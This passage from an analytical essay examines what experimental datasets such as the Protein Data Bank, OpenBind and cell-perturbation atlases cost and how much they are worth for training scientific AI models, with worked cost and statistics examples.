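The archive is best known today for making AlphaFold2 possible. This Google DeepMind model predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and came first in an international prediction contest in 2020. Listgarten (2024), in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*, notes that it learned from about 170,000 proteins with known structures, plus 350,000 sequences without them. The archive had only 10,000 structures in 1999, so about 94% of the training structures must have come from the two decades before the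 contest, although the data is often said to have taken five decades to collect. During those two decades, laboratories cut the time needed to determine a small protein's structure from years to days or weeks.

### How the cost per use fell

Most laboratories paid for a structure to answer a narrow question, such as how an enzyme works or where a drug attaches to it. They had their answers before anyone trained AlphaFold2, so its developers got the data almost free. Spreading a fixed cost over more uses in this way is called amortisation. If a dataset costs $C$ and each use adds a cost $a$, then $U$ uses cost

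$$\frac{C}{U} + a$$

each. At $100,000 per structure, AlphaFold2's training structures cost $17 billion. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* describes a collection of more than 214 million predicted structures, which works out at about $79 of experimental data per prediction. If only one prediction in 1,260 saved somebody a $100,000 experiment, the savings would equal the whole cost of the data. The true savings are hard to estimate, because some predictions are wrong and many are for proteins that nobody would have paid to measure.

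The structures were valuable long before AlphaFold2. Between 2010 and 2018, American regulators approved 171 new small-molecule drugs. The PDB had structural information on about 88% of their targets, and Berman and Burley report that structure-guided methods produced more than 70% of the drugs. Old structures also make new ones easier to obtain. Over 90% of new X-ray structures now start from an earlier structure or a computed model, which supplies information that the X-ray measurement loses. A target example can therefore lower the price of the next one, which the break-even ratios in earlier sections leave out.

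This reuse depended on deposit rules. Crystallographers published guidelines for depositing structures in 1989, and most journals eventually required a deposit for publication. Checking and archiving a new structure cost about $420 in 2023, less than 1% of the cost of measuring even an easy one. Keeping it in the archive cost another $10 a year.

Reuse can cost more than this when files lack a common format. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites a project that spent 329.5 hours over six months reconciling nine files from a cancer-imaging archive. Only 41 fields appeared in three or more of the files. At $40 an hour, the work comes to about $1,460 per file, and the next project would have to repeat it.

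In medicine, amortising the cost of a trial by reusing its samples can also save years of waiting. In the interview *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan describes how Artera AI built a model that predicts which prostate-cancer patients will respond to a hormone-blocking therapy. The company used stored samples from large trials that other companies had already finished, so the patients' outcomes were known from the start. Such samples are hard to get because many trials measure one or two markers and then throw the tissue away, and companies that keep it are often unwilling to share it.

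### Why proteins were a favourable case

We know about the PDB's later use as training data because it succeeded. A funder in 1971 could not have known which archive would be used to train a famous model, so a fair average cost would include the archives that never were. If funders had paid $1 billion each for 20 archives and only one had led to something like AlphaFold2, that success would have cost $20 billion rather than $1 billion.

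Listgarten argues that structure prediction may have been the only problem in biology, or even in all of science, that DeepMind could have solved so well. The task was easy to define numerically, enough data already existed, and researchers could check predictions against known structures held out of training. Few other problems have all these advantages. Even for RNA, a close relative of DNA that folds into complex shapes, there were only 1,663 known structures in 2022.

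The shift from old proteins to new ones also seems fairly mild in nature. Naef and Bronstein suggest that natural proteins reuse a limited number of overall shapes, or folds, and that the PDB already covers most of them. When researchers applied AlphaFold2 to known protein sequences on a large scale, they found only one new fold. Coverage is much worse for proteins with drug molecules attached. Of 11,016 high-quality structures from more than 500 protein families, over 45% came from ten families. This is one reason models of such structures do worse on unfamiliar cases.

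The PDB would also have been difficult to fund as a planned project. In the FAS interview, Kalil says that researchers tend to propose datasets that a grant of $500,000 to $1 million can cover. At $100,000 per structure, such a grant would pay for five to ten structures. The archive grew to its present size because tens of thousands of scientists each had their own reasons to measure a few structures.

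### Materials and data factories

Materials scientists have no comparable archive, and it would be harder for them to build one. Inside a living cell, a protein's sequence nearly determines its shape, so a database can pair each sequence with a structure. A chemical formula determines much less about a material's properties. Carbon steel, for example, is hard and brittle after rapid cooling but soft after slow cooling, so an archive that recorded only formula and hardness would contain conflicting values for the same formula. Other properties depend on the surface, on the boundaries between crystal grains, or on the temperature and stress during the measurement.

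Two teams can also follow the same recipe and get different results because vacuum chambers get dirty and instruments drift out of calibration. Suppose that results vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 5%, while repeated measurements within one laboratory vary by 1%. If one laboratory measures two alloys, the difference between them is uncertain by about 1.4%. If two laboratories measure one alloy each, it is uncertain by about 7.2%. A new alloy that is 5% stronger would therefore stand out only if the same laboratory measured both alloys.

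One proposed solution is a data factory, which would make and measure large numbers of materials with the same equipment and record every processing step. This would make comparisons between its materials reliable, but a model trained on its data could learn the peculiarities of that factory. The operators would have to repeat some of the recipes elsewhere to check whether it had.

The rival strategy is to simulate many candidates using little compute for each, run better simulations on the promising ones, and make only a few in the laboratory. It appeals to companies that already have a lot of computing power. IFP, an American think tank, cites GNoME and MatterGen as examples. Both models propose new crystals and were trained on calculated properties instead of measured ones.

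In the 2026 results described earlier, few of Di Gianluca and colleagues' arc-melting attempts produced a new ordered crystal, but Reents and colleagues used a moderate number of measurements to remove most of the error in simulated formation energies.

Simulating first therefore makes sense for properties that depend mainly on the ideal crystal, if some measurements are available to correct the results. The case for data factories is stronger for properties such as strength or battery lifetime, where processing and defects matter more. These factories are too new to have a success rate to compare with that of arc melting.

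### OpenBind: what it announced and what it has delivered

OpenBind, a British-led consortium, is trying to build the missing archive for drug molecules attached to proteins. The UK government's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* presented the project in June 2025. The budget and five-year target are in *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium*, from Diamond Light Source, the X-ray facility that hosts the project. The first data came out in May 2026.

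| | Announced | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | More than 500,000 in five years | 925 observed binding events |
| Drug-like compounds | Not specified | 699, with binding strengths for 601 |
| Proteins | Many, for a range of diseases | One, from a virus |

The counts in the last column come from the University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026). In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026), the consortium says it generated 800 high-quality measurements in seven months, and that datasets of this size used to take years. Even if all 925 binding events date from those seven months, that is about 130 a month. Reaching 500,000 in five years would take about 8,300 a month, 63 times as many. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) reports that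 the structural data builds on earlier research by the antiviral project ASAP Discovery, so the new output may be smaller still.

The government promised up to £8 million, which would be £16 per structure if it covered all 500,000. The full cost must be higher, since the government money supports only the first phase and the project uses an existing national X-ray facility. Still, these structures should be much cheaper than the PDB average. Once a laboratory can crystallise a protein reliably, it can expose the crystals to hundreds of compounds, which spreads the fixed cost of preparing the protein over many structures.

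Each new protein brings a new fixed cost, however, and models probably need data on new proteins most. The whole first release concerns one protein from enterovirus A71, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). A model could learn from it how other compounds bind to that protein, but would learn little about other proteins. Naef and Bronstein note that drug designers usually want many measurements on a single target, while machine learning probably needs many targets.

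OpenBind plans to add targets from COVID-19, malaria, dengue, Zika and cancer. It also plans blind challenges, in which teams predict new results before seeing them. The challenges will be a better test of the project than the number of structures, especially if some of their proteins are unlike those already released.

### Cell atlases and automated laboratories

Cell-perturbation atlases are further along. Xaira Therapeutics has trained a model on 25.6 million perturbed cells. At the 2025 prices used earlier, a billion cells would cost about $93 million in consumables and sequencing, or perhaps less than $18 million with the newer kit.

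A billion cells could cover about 360 cell types or states, with 10,000 perturbations in each and 280 cells per perturbation. The same money could instead buy a billion cells in Xaira's original seven contexts, 39 times the original number. The broader atlas would probably be far more useful for predicting responses in a new cell type.

Most of the large figures for automated laboratories are still budgets. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* will direct up to £137 million to using AI in research, starting with drugs and treatments, but only part of that will pay for experiments. IFP lists autonomous laboratories at two American national laboratories and a call for proposals for laboratories that scientists could program remotely. A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but checking the results took much longer.

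IFP warns that automation suits well-defined searches, such as trying every temperature in a range, while exploratory work still needs people. A laboratory must be built around particular questions. Automation can therefore make repeated experiments of one kind very cheap without making the first experiment of another kind much cheaper, and a buyer facing an unfamiliar shift often needs that first experiment.

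Changing the measurement can save more than automating the old one. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, describes a method that produced about 776,000 measurements of how stably proteins fold, and a project that probed the chemistry of about two million RNA sequences. Naef and Bronstein recommend collecting more data of this kind, even if it is noisy or unreadable to people, as long as a model can learn from it. Mahajan reports that the drug company Recursion stopped staining cells with dyes before photographing them because the dyes made no difference to its models. Unstained cells can also stay alive, so the company can watch them change over days or weeks.

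Cheap measurements are good value only if their errors are mostly random. Suppose a careful measurement costs $1,000 and has an error with a standard deviation of 1, while a cheap one costs $1 and has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, plus a constant bias of 0.5. For $1,000, the average of the cheap measurements has an expected squared error of 0.275, compared with 1 for the single careful one. For $10,000, the careful measurements are better, with an expected squared error of 0.1 compared with 0.253 for the cheap ones. Naef co-founded a company that generates large biological datasets, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

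Figures for the cost of an experiment before and after automation are scarce. Plasmidsaurus, which automated an existing sequencing workflow, charges $15 to check a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but Mahajan does not give the earlier price. OpenBind has reported its gain in speed, but the saving per structure is unclear. A buyer would do better to ask a laboratory for its current price per usable result than to assume that automation has generally lowered prices.

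### A slow trial of fast-changing models

Some data is out of date by the time it is published. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 participants to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. On the primary endpoint, the main measure of success, four of the 77 participants who had help from a model succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

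The trial had too few successes to show much about small or moderate effects, even for the models it tested. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate. The success rate with help would have had to reach about 17% for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

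The newer models add a concept shift, since the same novice with the same task may now get better advice. But parts of the trial remain useful. The success rate without help doesn't depend on which models exist, so it can still serve as a rough baseline for similar people and tasks. Reusing the protocol and scoring rules makes the next trial cheaper. The results can also help check faster tests. If the 2025 models did well on written laboratory questions but gave people little practical help, a newer model's higher score on those questions is weak evidence that it would help more.

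A protein structure from 1980 is still useful because the protein hasn't changed. Channing and Ghosh argue more generally that datasets remain useful for decades, while most models are soon superseded. Data about how people use a particular model is an exception, because it becomes outdated when the model does.

The laboratory work took three months and publication took about six more, so faster experiments would have reduced only the smaller part of the delay. Researchers could keep such a trial running, add a group with the latest model every few months and release each result once they have checked it. Each new group would need a concurrent comparison group, in case the recruits or staff had changed.

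### Unpublished failures and late results

Delays like this affect most experimental data, and many results are never published. Ding cites a study of completed social-science experiments, which found that researchers never submitted many of the null results for publication. Chemists also tend to report the reactions that worked. Other laboratories may then pay to repeat experiments that have already failed.

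Models trained on the published results get a distorted picture. Suppose 30% of attempts at a reaction succeed, and chemists publish every success but only a tenth of the failures. The published success rate is then

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 81\%.$$

Chemists are more likely to publish failures that surprised them, so no simple weight can recover the ordinary ones. Giving each published failure a weight of ten would correct for the unpublished failures if the published ones were a random tenth of the total.

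Recovering the failures can be useful. In one project that Ding describes, chemists trained a model on old laboratory records, including failed attempts to grow crystals in hot water under pressure. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced people, so the failure rate was halved. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from including the failed attempts. Measuring that would require a second model trained only on the successes.

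A failed experiment is most useful when its record includes the conditions and enough measurements to explain the failure. If an antibody shows no sign of binding to its target, it may bind weakly, or the cells may have produced too little of it. In the second case, recording only "no binding" would mislead a model. Recording conditions automatically during the experiment takes little effort, but reconstructing them years later may be impossible.

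### What the same money would have bought in computing

None of these records includes a comparison with general scaling. IFP estimates that the final training run of Evo2, a large model of DNA, would have cost about $10 million at market prices. The figure for GenCast, a weather model, was probably closer to $10,000. The $20 billion it might take to replace the PDB would pay for 2,000 runs like Evo2's, but nobody knows how well those models would have predicted protein structures without the archive. Researchers can measure how much later structures added by retraining a structure predictor on part of the PDB, but they can't find out what would have happened if funders had spent the money on computers instead.

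Protein structures from 1990 are still useful training data, long after the computers of that year became obsolete. So if a dataset will stay useful, it can make sense to start collecting it early and buy computing power later, when it is cheaper. The argument is weaker if the experiments are also getting cheaper quickly.

Some people expect general-purpose models to overtake specialised scientific ones as computing power grows. IFP replies that the general models would need the same experimental datasets, either to train on or to analyse. That is a good reason to think the data will stay valuable, but it isn't enough to decide how a laboratory should divide next year's budget.

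OpenBind could supply part of the missing comparison. Its £8 million is roughly the price of one Evo2 run, and its blind challenges will provide new test data. Before each challenge, the consortium could train one model on its new structures and a second on only older structures, spending the cost of the new structures on extra computing power for the second model. Both models would then predict the same unseen results, and their predictions would be scored separately for familiar and unfamiliar proteins.
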